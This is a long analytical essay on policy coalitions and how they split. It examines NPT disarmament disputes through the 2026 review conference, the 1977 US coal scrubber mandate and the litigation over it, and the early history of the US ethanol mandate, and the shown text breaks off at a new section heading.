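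By November 2026 the two governments had fought a war over the question without settling it. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to one senior source whose account Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'* relayed from another outlet. Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not go abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Qatar and Pakistan proposed that Iran keep the right to enrich to 3.67%, the same ceiling as in 2015, in exchange for some sanctions relief. An Iranian diplomat quoted in 1news.az's *Iran will keep enriched uranium on its territory* said that Tehran was studying the idea seriously. In early December the head of Russia's state nuclear company also supported enrichment up to an agreed level, according to Tehran Times'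 *Russia backs Iran's right to uranium enrichment for peaceful purposes*.

### The promises of 1995 and 2000

Disarmament was disputed at the review conferences from the beginning. In 1980 Article VI already drew the most intense debate, and most participants thought the nuclear powers had not done enough.

The non-nuclear states' best chance to press the nuclear powers on disarmament came in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. A majority of members could have chosen a short extension and made the next one depend on progress. Many non-nuclear states had doubts about a permanent treaty because they saw the five-year reviews and the periodic decision on extension as their only leverage, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The nuclear powers made several gestures in the weeks before the conference on extension, including reaffirming Article VI and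 joining in a Security Council resolution on helping non-nuclear states under nuclear attack. A UN forum also agreed to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons.

On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. It also adopted principles that called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, an early agreement to end the production of weapons material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution supported a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which mattered most to Arab governments because Israel is outside the treaty. Governments finished a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. They have not concluded a treaty on weapons material or on the Middle Eastern zone.

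In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that international law requires states to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. This strengthened the non-nuclear states' reading of Article VI, but an advisory opinion cannot compel any state to disarm.

At the 2000 conference, the New Agenda Coalition, a group of governments including Mexico, Ireland, Egypt and South Africa, won agreement on thirteen practical steps toward disarmament. In one, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Others were to bring the test ban into force and to preserve the 1972 treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. Delegates at the 2005 review conference spent much of their time arguing over the agenda, partly because the United States would not treat the promises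 of 2000 as the starting point, and they reached no agreement on substance.

In 2010 members adopted a 64-point action plan, which *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot 2026) lists among the successes of the review process. No review conference has agreed on a substantive document since. The 2015 conference broke down when the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone that members had supported in 1995.

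### The ban treaty and the warhead count

Some non-nuclear states stopped waiting for the nuclear-armed states to disarm. In July 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use them. It came into force in 2021, and its members remained in the NPT. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies stayed away from the negotiations. The treaty states outright what its members had always understood Article VI of the NPT to mean, but because it is so explicit, no nuclear-armed state has joined.

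The nuclear powers can point to a fall of more than 80% in the number of American and Russian warheads. A National Academy of Sciences report that Timerbaev cites put the combined American and Soviet total at 60,000 to 80,000 at its peak. In January 2025 the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads, of which about 11,000 (90%) were American or Russian, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

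It is hard to say how much the NPT contributed to these cuts. Most came after the Cold War, either under agreements between Washington and Moscow or because the two governments retired weapons they no longer wanted. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China is expanding its arsenal, and France has announced that it will expand its own.

### The conferences of 2022 and 2026

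Russia alone blocked agreement at the 2022 review conference because the draft final text referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied. The 2026 conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, also ended without agreement, with wider disagreement among the parties.

The immediate cause was a sentence in the draft saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Iran had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, but the word "never" arguably goes further than the treaty, since Article X allows any member to leave. The conference president, Do Hung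 Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members, so neither side had to block it in public.

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about a great deal, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Early versions called for talks on a successor to New START, but the last version asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. Elbahtimy (2026), who followed the final day, lists other losses in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. A paragraph on sharing nuclear weapons with allies was removed. Washington and Moscow had also left the subject out of the treaty itself almost sixty years earlier. An earlier version of the draft required the nuclear powers to discuss their progress reports with the other members in every review cycle, but the last required only one discussion, in a closed meeting. Non-nuclear states did defeat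 an American attempt to remove support for the test ban.

Observers disagree about how much the dispute over Iran explains the 2026 conference's failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the quarrel over Iran distracted attention from the weakness of the draft itself. Elbahtimy's account supports Wan, since it describes widespread indifference among governments that usually defend the treaty. A draft with stronger text on disarmament might still have failed over Iran, but more governments would have regretted its failure.

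### Which of these disputes were fractures

The argument over Article VI counts as a fracture because incompatible purposes caused it and it arose when members applied the treaty. The nuclear powers meant to keep their arsenals for as long as they found them useful, which is incompatible with disarmament on any timetable that others would accept. More money or better officials would not have resolved that conflict. Their other aim, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, does not prevent disarmament and could make it easier. The split appeared when review conferences had to judge whether anyone had kept the Article VI promise, and it followed the positions governments had taken in 1967 and 1968.

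The failed conferences are weaker evidence of a fracture than they seem. Russia's objection in 2022 came from its invasion of Ukraine, and a country in that position might have blocked almost any treaty's final document. European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* argues that deeper disagreements about disarmament lay behind that failure. This is plausible, but members came close to consensus despite those disagreements. The 2015 failure is better evidence, because some governments thought the Middle Eastern zone was part of what they had received in exchange for making the treaty permanent.

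India's 1974 nuclear test does not count as a fracture of the coalition, since India was not part of it. The 2008 exemption for India is harder to classify. The suppliers agreed to it by consensus, so their group did not split, but a few dozen exporters had changed the terms of nuclear trade for a country outside the treaty without amending the treaty itself.

Iran's case contains two disputes. The first is whether Iran hid work that it should have declared, which would break the rules. More thorough inspection might settle that. The second is whether a non-nuclear state may enrich uranium at all, which is a disagreement about what the treaty is for. Even the most thorough inspection would not resolve it, because Washington wants Iran to stop all enrichment, including at levels that suit a power station. Here the members' ends conflict, as the thesis predicts. One group wants the treaty to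 keep certain states from being able to make bombs, while the other wants it to forbid only the bombs themselves.

None of this has led to repeal, but members still dispute the treaty's aims. In some ways the nuclear powers have taken it over, since they can block any amendment and the other members gave up their most useful vote in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

### Whether the ambiguity is failing

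BASIC, a British research group, argues in *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026) that the perceived imbalance over disarmament erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis. At the closing session of the treaty review in May 2026, one speaker told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless (UN News, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus*, 2026). Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) finds divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty can function day to day without agreed conference documents, calling it "self-soothing".

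The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) says that the treaty should not be judged by whether a review conference agrees on a final document, and that most members remain committed. The treaty's record supports this view. American intelligence feared 15 new nuclear states, but the National Security Archive counts five since 1968: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave up its weapons. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

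This record probably overstates the treaty's effect. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out because they wanted to keep their nuclear options open, so the low rate of cheating among members partly reflects who joined. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that domestic politics may have mattered more than international rules, and two of the cases in the American records fit her view. West Germany signed after Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty, became chancellor in 1969. Australia's prime minister resisted a commitment to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and its atomic energy officials were confident that they could build a weapon quickly. Australia ratified in 1973, after a Labor government took office.

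The treaty's ambiguity also helped it gain members. Australian officials would not consider signing without an interpretation that allowed an ally to station nuclear weapons on their soil. If the text had settled that question or set a date for disarmament, either the superpowers or some of the countries the treaty was meant to restrain would have stayed out. Timerbaev says that without Article VI, the non-nuclear states would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons. A clear treaty probably could not have won nearly universal membership, and inspectors now work in many countries that once had reasons to build a bomb.

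Disagreement over Article VI has mostly hindered new decisions. Members can keep accepting inspections and refraining from building weapons without agreeing about the article, but they cannot draft a joint plan without facing the disagreement. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes strong support in speeches and weak follow-through, which is roughly what one would expect. The treaty may well last for decades in this condition, but it will be poorly suited to handling anything its drafters did not settle.

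Iran could show whether that is too optimistic. Two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed inspected facilities in Iran, a treaty member, while North Korea left the treaty and kept its weapons. In November 2026 Iran's foreign minister said that the country's official nuclear doctrine had not changed, according to Tehran Times' *Iran’s enriched uranium to be used solely in line with national needs*. He also said that whether to stay in the treaty was a serious strategic discussion with arguments on both sides.

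## The 1977 scrubber mandate and the coalition behind it

A 1977 American air pollution law required new coal-fired power plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit, which in practice meant installing scrubbers. Environmental groups, which wanted cleaner air, supported it alongside producers and miners of high-sulphur coal, who wanted to keep their customers. Yandle treated this as a model alliance of moral and commercial interests, but it split within two years of winning.

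The best-known history of the episode is Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), whose subtitle calls the result "a multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers".

### Sulphur, scrubbers and the 1971 standard

Burning coal turns the sulphur in it into sulphur dioxide, a gas that contributes to respiratory illness and acid rain. American power plants emitted 18.6 million tons of it in 1975, according to *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the regulation that carried out the 1977 law.

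A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a plant's smoke. A wet scrubber sprays the exhaust with a slurry of water and lime or ground limestone. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the slurry to form solids, mainly calcium sulphite and calcium sulphate, which the plant has to drain and dispose of as sludge. A dry scrubber uses much less water, so the exhaust stays hot, and fabric filters catch the dried particles. Coal companies can also wash coal before it is burned, which cuts emissions by 20% to 40%, according to Brady's (1982) review of Ackerman and Hassler's book.

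In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited large new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat from their fuel. American coals differ in sulphur content by a factor of ten. If every plant removed 70% of its sulphur dioxide, some would still emit 3 pounds per million BTU and others only 0.3, according to the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*, which summarises an earlier article by Ackerman and Hassler. EPA chose 1.2 pounds so that a plant with a scrubber could burn typical eastern coal. At 70% removal, this implies that such coal would emit about 4 pounds untreated.

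But the rule limited only what left the chimney, so a plant could comply without a scrubber by burning western coal that emitted 1 pound untreated. Many utilities preferred this because early scrubbers were expensive and often broke down. The head of American Electric Power, the country's largest privately owned utility, spent $3.5 million on advertisements attacking scrubbers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers*. Two senior federal officials publicly protested the campaign. Meanwhile, utilities from Illinois to Louisiana were buying more western coal.

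### The bargain of 1977

Environmental groups came to favour scrubbers during disputes over older plants. Utilities had proposed "intermittent" controls, used only when pollution was at its worst, and environmentalists thought regulators would struggle to check them. A scrubber was a familiar machine that every plant could be told to install. Requiring scrubbers could also protect the West, where plants could meet the 1971 limit without any equipment by burning local low-sulphur coal. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two chapters of the Navajo Tribe petitioned EPA to require a 90% cut at new plants.

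Eastern coal producers and the United Mine Workers wanted to stop utilities from switching to western coal. If every new plant had to scrub its smoke no matter which coal it burned, a utility in the Midwest would have little reason to pay for coal from a thousand miles away.

Environmentalists had a reasonable case for this bargain, based on emissions. For example, local coal that would emit 6 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU untreated would emit 0.6 pounds with a scrubber that removes 90%. That is less than western coal that emits 1 pound without a scrubber. But if the plant scrubbed the western coal too, removing only 70%, it would emit 0.3 pounds, half as much as with scrubbed local coal. A scrubbing rule therefore reduced emissions from either coal but weakened the incentive to use the cleaner one.

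According to the Cato Institute's summary, Congress had to decide whether to require full scrubbing and whether to lower the 1.2-pound ceiling. Environmental groups most wanted full scrubbing with a low ceiling, which utilities and eastern coal interests opposed. Environmentalists and eastern coal interests rejected optional scrubbing with a high ceiling. In Ackerman and Hassler's account, the remaining options were full scrubbing with a high ceiling, which protected eastern coal, and a low ceiling that each utility could meet as it chose. The mine workers' union lobbied alongside the National Clean Air Coalition, and the low ceiling was soon dropped.

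Some environmentalists adopted their allies' arguments. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that eastern high-sulphur coal was "having a hard time getting a market" because western coal was cheap. The Natural Resources Defense Council's representative objected that trains carrying coal east used a lot of oil. Ackerman and Hassler replied that the coal might be replacing oil in power plants.

Neither the House bill nor the Senate bill contained an explicit percentage requirement. The conference committee that reconciled them added one. New plants had to achieve "a percentage reduction" compared with burning untreated fuel, but the law did not specify the percentage. It required EPA to weigh cost, energy needs and other environmental effects, and EPA still had to set the ceiling. The committee's report allowed the percentage to vary by fuel type if this did not undermine the law's purposes,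 "such as maximizing the use of locally available fuel". President Carter signed the law on 7 August 1977.

The parties to the later lawsuit agreed on a list of these purposes. One was to reduce emissions "as much as practicable" to leave room for economic growth. Another was to make new plants burn high-sulphur coal, so that older plants, whose emissions were harder to control, could use the low-sulphur coal. These two aims conflict whenever the cleanest choice for a new plant is low-sulphur coal with a scrubber.

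It is less clear how far the coalition caused the law. In 1984 the economist Robert Crandall described a wider alliance that also included defenders of declining industry in the Northeast and Midwest, who wanted protection from the growing West. Smith, who worked at EPA, and Randle, who had worked there, attacked Ackerman and Hassler's evidence on costs and emissions in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) but did not dispute their story about the coalition. But two groups lobbying together does not show that the law would have failed without either of them. The Sierra Club had asked EPA for 90% scrubbing before Congress acted, and legislators also wanted to push utilities into developing better technology. The coalition's influence is easier to see in the committee reports, where Ackerman and Hassler found repeated calls to protect eastern coal.

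### The split over the 1979 rule

In September 1978 EPA proposed that every new plant remove 85% of its potential sulphur dioxide, whatever coal it burned. The ceiling would stay at 1.2 pounds, with three exemptions a month. Environmentalists and coal producers could both support scrubbing, but they disagreed about the ceiling.

A scrubber that removes 90% of the sulfur dioxide lets a plant burn coal up to ten times dirtier than the ceiling would otherwise allow. Under a limit of 1.2 pounds, the plant can burn 12-pound coal, so nearly all coal in the ground qualifies. Under a limit of 0.55 pounds, the cut-off is 5.5 pounds, so the plant can't burn the 6-pound coal in the example above.

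Washing the coal first would help. If washing removes a third of the sulphur, 6-pound coal becomes 4-pound coal, and a 90% scrubber then cuts emissions to 0.4 pounds. A working group from EPA, the Energy Department, the president's economic advisers and other bodies concluded that a lower ceiling could therefore cut eastern emissions cheaply. EPA modelled ceilings of 0.80 and 0.55 pounds and, in internal memoranda in January and March 1979, cited the results as grounds for lowering the limit. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) later said that by 9 March all three options under active consideration had a ceiling of 0.55 pounds.

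The draft leaked, and the coal industry mobilised. EPA received almost 300 written comments after its official deadline. Of the 53 from members of Congress, EDF counted 22 that came from industry or argued its case. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Senate majority leader, met in his office on 23 April with EPA's administrator, Douglas Costle, a senior White House aide and officials of the National Coal Association. Byrd told them how strongly he felt about the standard's effect on coal reserves. They met again on 2 May. President Carter was briefed on 30 April, at a meeting that EPA did not record in its public file.

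By then EPA and the coal association had compared figures. EPA estimated that under a 0.55 ceiling, 5% to 10% of reserves in northern Appalachia and 12% to 25% in the eastern Midwest would need more than 90% scrubbing even after washing. The association's figures were within five percentage points of these, although EDF called the association's claims false. EPA then changed its assumptions about buyers, supposing that utilities would want a 10% safety margin and would avoid any coal that needed more than a 90% cut from washing and scrubbing combined. On that assumption, a plant burning 6-pound coal would wash out a third of the sulphur and scrub away 85% of the rest, leaving 0.6 pounds, which is above the proposed limit.

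EPA kept the ceiling at 1.2 pounds. It accepted that stricter control was technically feasible, but argued that a tighter limit would lead cautious utilities to stop buying some eastern coal. It said this "would be counter to one of the basic purposes of the 1977 Amendments", which was to encourage the use of higher-sulphur coal. The environmental groups' former allies could now use the law's stated purposes against them.

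The agency also dropped the uniform percentage. Dry scrubbing looked much cheaper than wet scrubbing for low-sulphur coal, as long as the plant did not have to remove 90%. The final rule of June 1979 therefore required 90% removal, or as little as 70% if the plant's emissions stayed below 0.6 pounds. The table shows how this sliding scale applied to coals of different sulphur content.

| Emissions if untreated (pounds per million BTU) | Removal required | Emissions after scrubbing |
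|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 12 | 90% | 1.2 |

Both halves of the old coalition had reason to dislike the scale. The Sierra Club wanted 90% scrubbing everywhere, especially in the West. Eastern producers lost some protection because western coal now needed less scrubbing than theirs. EPA admitted that a uniform 90% rule would have kept more western coal out of the East, but considered the extra benefit marginal. The coal producers did, however, get the ceiling they wanted.

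### *Sierra Club v. Costle*

The lawsuits followed the same divisions. The Sierra Club and California's air pollution board challenged the sliding scale, while EDF challenged the ceiling. Electric utilities challenged the 90% maximum as too strict but defended both the scale and the ceiling, and the National Coal Association joined the case to defend the ceiling against EDF. On 29 April 1981 the court upheld the whole rule.

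The Sierra Club argued that EPA had to require 90% removal of sulphur dioxide from plants burning low-sulphur coal because wet scrubbers could achieve it. Judge Wald answered that the law required "a percentage reduction" but not the same percentage everywhere, and that EPA had to weigh cost and energy as well as technical capability. The Sierra Club had also quoted Senator Pete Domenici as saying that the House version required equal percentages. But Domenici had been urging his colleagues to reject such a rule, and the conference report then allowed EPA to set a range.

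EDF argued that EPA had dropped a stricter limit because of improper meetings and political pressure after the comment period closed. It did not ask the court to decide whether 1.2 pounds was the right ceiling. The court held that the Clean Air Act did not forbid such meetings, and that EDF had had weeks to answer the coal association's data. Pressure from Congress would invalidate a rule only if it pushed the agency to consider factors that the law made irrelevant and if it affected the result. The judges saw no persuasive evidence of either. Concern for eastern coal reserves was one of the law's purposes, so Byrd had little need to raise factors outside the law.

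The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) considered the ruling notable partly because it approved White House and congressional input into rule-making. EDF may still have been right to suspect that politics had changed the number. The court said that presidential prodding could alter a result in ways judges could not police, as long as the public record supported the final rule.

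### What the mandate cost and what it did to emissions

Ackerman and Hassler claimed that the 1979 rule would cost the public tens of billions of dollars to achieve goals that other methods could reach "more cheaply, more quickly, and more surely". They preferred washing coal at old plants and letting new plants meet a lower emissions ceiling by any method. They also said that some of the most populous parts of the country would have worse air than if EPA had kept the 1971 standard. They cited projections from an EPA consultant's model that full scrubbing would raise midwestern emissions in 1995 by 171,000 tons, or about 3%.

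Smith and Randle replied that this was a forecast for full scrubbing, which EPA had considered but not adopted. In the same consultant's model, the final rule cut midwestern emissions by 186,000 tons compared with the 1971 standard, and national emissions by about 3.4 million tons, or 14%. They put the final rule's capital cost from 1983 to 2000 at $48 billion, compared with $40 billion under the 1971 standard and $82 billion under the 1978 proposal. A simple low ceiling would have cost almost the same as the final rule, and the difference in emissions between the two was smaller than the model's margin of error.

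They also disagreed about enforcement. Ackerman and Hassler thought inspectors could easily sample low-sulphur coal but that a universal scrubbing rule would overwhelm them. Smith and Randle noted that low-sulphur coal typically cost 20% more, which gave utilities and coal suppliers a reason to cheat. A utility that had already paid for a scrubber had less to gain by switching it off.

Smith and Randle are more convincing about the rule EPA adopted, but their case depends on dry scrubbers costing as little as EPA expected. The model predicted slightly higher emissions in the Midwest if dry scrubbing cost as much as wet scrubbing. Smith had also managed one of the EPA studies they cited. Both sides relied on forecasts, including EPA's forecast of about 350 new coal plants by 1995. Utilities built far fewer. Ackerman and Hassler's criticism still applies to uniform full scrubbing, which the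 Sierra Club had asked for and eastern coal interests had welcomed.

They attributed the increase to strict rules that applied only to new plants. As Reason's *Political Pollution* summarised the argument, utilities would keep old plants running longer and postpone expensive new ones. EPA partly agreed, and defended the sliding scale by arguing that costlier requirements could delay "the retirement of older, poorly controlled plants".

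*Grandfathering Coal* (2016) discusses a book by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who argue that exempting existing plants from much of the Clean Air Act discouraged utilities from upgrading or replacing them. According to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*, utilities kept old coal plants open for decades longer than legislators expected, and Revesz and Lienke estimate that the resulting pollution killed hundreds of thousands of people. The scrubber mandate widened the cost gap between old and new plants, so it probably made the problem worse. But it accounts for only part of those deaths, because the exemption dates from 1970 and utilities also used loopholes, lawsuits and weak enforcement to keep the plants open.

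### Acid rain and the law of 1990

In the 1980s the argument moved to old plants, whose sulphur dioxide was contributing to acid rain in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Many of these plants could cut emissions most cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted large cuts, but high-sulphur coal producers and their miners feared job losses, and the Midwest's utilities and customers feared the cost. Crandall wrote about the resulting deadlock in 1984, and EBSCO describes a regional quarrel over scrubbers that lasted well into the decade.

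In 1983 Henry Waxman and Gerry Sikorski tried to rebuild the old bargain with a House bill that would have put scrubbers on the fifty largest emitters and spread the cost across electricity users in other regions. The bill failed. Byrd, who had defended the 1.2-pound ceiling, kept later acid rain bills off the Senate floor while he was majority leader. He gave up that post at the start of 1989, and President George H. W. Bush proposed a trading programme the same year.

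The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power plants and divided it into allowances, each permitting one ton. A plant could install a scrubber, change its coal, or buy allowances from a plant that had cut its emissions more than required. This resembled the proposal the coalition had defeated in 1977, a low emissions ceiling with optional scrubbing, except that the limit applied to the whole industry. Congress did offer extra allowances to some plants that installed scrubbers, but Byrd's amendment to compensate miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote. Many plants then switched to low-sulphur coal.

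The same law removed the percentage reduction from the definition of a new-plant standard, but only for as long as the national cap remains in force. Congress also told EPA to write new standards under which no new plant could emit more than the old rules would have allowed. EPA kept the percentage in its own regulations, however, and in 2006 it raised the maximum reduction it required. Eastern coal producers had lost their statutory guarantee, but a new plant still usually needed a scrubber.

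### Whether the coalition fractured

The 1979 dispute over the ceiling meets the conditions for a fracture. It arose when EPA applied the law, and the two sides divided according to what they had wanted beforehand. EPA's and the coal association's estimates of the reserves at risk were close, so the two sides were not simply confused about the facts. They still disagreed about whether cleaner air was worth losing a market for some eastern coal.

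EDF denied that a lower ceiling would reduce the production or use of coal, and EPA's modelling found little effect on the national total. The conflict was with producers in particular regions, who gained nothing if the sales they lost went to mines in Wyoming. It also depended on how much sulfur dioxide scrubbers could remove. With 95% removal, a plant could have burned 11-pound coal under a 0.55 ceiling, and both groups could have had most of what they wanted. But in 1979 EPA did not expect utilities to trust scrubbers even at 90% on washed coal, so better technology could not settle the dispute in time.

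The Sierra Club's case against the sliding scale did not split the coalition, because eastern coal producers also stood to gain from a uniform 90% requirement. The pressure for a variable rule came mainly from people worried about the cost of a uniform one. The acid rain fight did put former allies on opposite sides, but it was not a split over the 1977 mandate, because it concerned new legislation for plants that the mandate had not covered.

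When the coalition split, the coal producers got their way on the issue that mattered most to them, without any change to the statute. The environmental groups still got scrubbers on new plants and lower projected emissions than under the 1971 standard. But they failed to win a low ceiling, first in Congress in 1977 and again in 1979 at EPA, where the coal producers had the support of the Senate majority leader.

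## The US ethanol mandate since 2005: farm income, energy security and climate

Since 2006, US law has required oil refiners to add a set volume of plant-based fuel, mostly corn ethanol, to the country's petrol and diesel. Corn growers wanted a larger market for their crop, energy-security advocates wanted less imported oil, and some environmental groups wanted lower greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the environmental groups turned against the mandate within a few years, but it has kept growing without their support. In the scrubber case, by contrast, both partners continued to support the law while disputing its terms.

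### Gallons, credits and thresholds

Congress created the mandate, called the Renewable Fuel Standard, in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. Refiners had to use 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006 and 7.5 billion by 2012. The Energy Independence and Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 19 December 2007, raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022. Corn ethanol could supply at most 15 billion gallons of that. The rest had to be "advanced" fuels, mainly cellulosic fuel, which is made from switchgrass, corn stalks, wood waste and other fibrous material that people don't eat.

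The law also required each fuel to produce less greenhouse gas than petrol or diesel, by a set margin, counting emissions from growing, processing, transporting and burning it. The table compares the law's targets for 2022 with the requirements for 2026 in EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026). The 2026 figures exclude the extra volumes that make up for exempted refineries. Biomass-based diesel and cellulosic fuel both count towards the advanced total.

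| Fuel | Required cut in emissions | 2022 target in the 2007 law (billion gallons) | 2026 requirement (billion credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, mostly corn ethanol | 20% | 15 | 15.00 |
| All advanced fuels | 50% | 21 | 10.82 |
| Biomass-based diesel | 50% | at least 1 | 8.86 |
| Cellulosic fuel | 60% | 16 | 1.36 |
| Total | | 36 | 25.82 |

The 20% threshold applied only to plants whose construction began after the law passed, and ethanol plants that burned natural gas or biomass were exempt if construction began by the end of 2009. Most of the corn ethanol industry was already running or under construction, so it could supply most of its share of the mandate without passing any climate test.

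Refiners prove compliance with tradable credits called Renewable Identification Numbers, or RINs. One RIN represents one gallon of ethanol or the equivalent energy in another fuel. The producer attaches it to the fuel, and whoever blends that fuel into petrol can detach the RIN and sell it. Each year EPA sets a percentage by dividing the required volume of renewable fuel by the petrol and diesel it expects obligated companies to sell. The percentage for 2026 was 15.5%, according to Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*, so a refiner that sells 100 million gallons of petrol and diesel must submit 15.5 million RINs. It can earn them by blending or buy them. RINs are cheap when refiners would have used that much ethanol anyway, and their price rises when the mandate requires more.

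### What each group expected

Corn sold for about $2 a bushel in 2005, and growers wanted reliable demand even when harvests were large. Refiners were already abandoning MTBE, a petrol additive that polluted groundwater. Ethanol was the obvious replacement, and the mandate guaranteed that refiners would keep buying it.

The United States then imported about 60% of its oil. Senator Richard Lugar and James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1999 that ethanol could reduce the power of Middle Eastern oil producers. They mainly meant cellulosic ethanol, but any ethanol made in the United States served the same purpose.

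The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) made the environmental case for ethanol in a 2004 report, *Growing Energy*. That case also rested on cellulosic fuel, and its supporters accepted corn ethanol as a step towards better fuels. Friends of the Earth and some others were suspicious from the start. In 2007 the environmental side won the emissions thresholds, a rule against crops from newly cleared land, and a definition of life-cycle emissions that covered indirect effects, including "significant emissions from land use changes". There was not yet an agreed method for calculating those emissions.

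The three purposes were compatible as long as the fuel that raised farm incomes also lowered emissions.

### Food prices and land, 2007–2010

Corn passed $7 a bushel in June 2008, and high food prices set off riots in Haiti, Egypt and elsewhere. Donald Mitchell, a World Bank economist, attributed 70% to 75% of the rise in food prices to biofuels and their side effects, which in his account included low grain stocks, speculation and export bans. The Bush administration put the share at about 3%. Much of the gap arose because the administration counted only American corn ethanol and left out most of those side effects.

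Texas, where cattle ranchers buy corn as feed, asked EPA to waive half the mandate. The law allows a waiver if the mandate would "severely harm" the economy of a state, a region or the country. EPA refused in August 2008. It read the law as requiring proof that the mandate itself caused severe harm, which is much harder to show than that severe harm occurred in a year of high prices.

The argument about land did more damage to the coalition. In February 2008, two months after Bush signed the second law, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues published a study in *Science* that estimated the emissions from clearing new land to replace crops used for fuel. Earlier studies had credited ethanol with the carbon that corn absorbs as it grows. Searchinger objected that the land would usually have grown a crop anyway. If an Iowa farmer sells corn to a distillery instead of a feedlot, grain prices rise,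 and farmers elsewhere plough up forest or grassland to replace the feed.

His team used a global model of agricultural markets to estimate how much land farmers would convert if annual output of American corn ethanol were 56 billion litres above its projected level. In the model, 12.8 million hectares of American cropland went to ethanol, and farmers brought 10.8 million hectares into cultivation worldwide, including in Brazil, India and China. The team then used records of past conversions to estimate which ecosystems farmers would clear and how much carbon each would release.

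Ethanol takes a long time to offset the emissions from land-use change. Without those emissions, the team put corn ethanol at 74 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, compared with 92 for petrol, a saving of about 20%. Land-use change added 104 grams a year when spread over 30 years, which made ethanol's emissions nearly double those of petrol. Land-use emissions therefore totalled about 3,100 grams (104 × 30), and ethanol saved about 18 a year. On these rounded figures, ethanol would take about 170 years to offset them, close to the published estimate of 167.

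Later modellers found a much smaller effect. In 2010 Thomas Hertel and colleagues allowed for higher yields, lower food consumption and the feed distilleries produce as a by-product, and estimated 27 grams, about a quarter of Searchinger's figure. They noted that even this was enough to cancel corn ethanol's climate benefit.

The 2007 law required EPA to settle on an estimate of ethanol's emissions. The agency's draft rule of 2009 found that, over 30 years, ethanol from a typical new gas-fired plant would emit 5% more than petrol, which infuriated farm-state politicians. Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, bargained for a clause in that year's climate bill that would have stopped EPA from counting land-use change abroad for several years. The bill died in the Senate, but the industry no longer needed the clause after EPA's final rule in 2010 put corn ethanol 21%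 below petrol, just past the threshold. EPA credited better satellite data, higher yields and more feed by-product. Those improvements were real, and Hertel's work supported a lower estimate, but the new figure also let the industry keep building.

Environmental groups left the coalition at different speeds. NRDC defended the law's safeguards while it campaigned against more support for corn. Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Working Group opposed the mandate itself. By 2010 many of them had joined livestock producers, grocery manufacturers and taxpayer groups against a separate tax credit of 45 cents a gallon for blending ethanol. Congress let the credit lapse at the end of 2011 but left the mandate in place.

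### The drought and the missing cellulosic fuel

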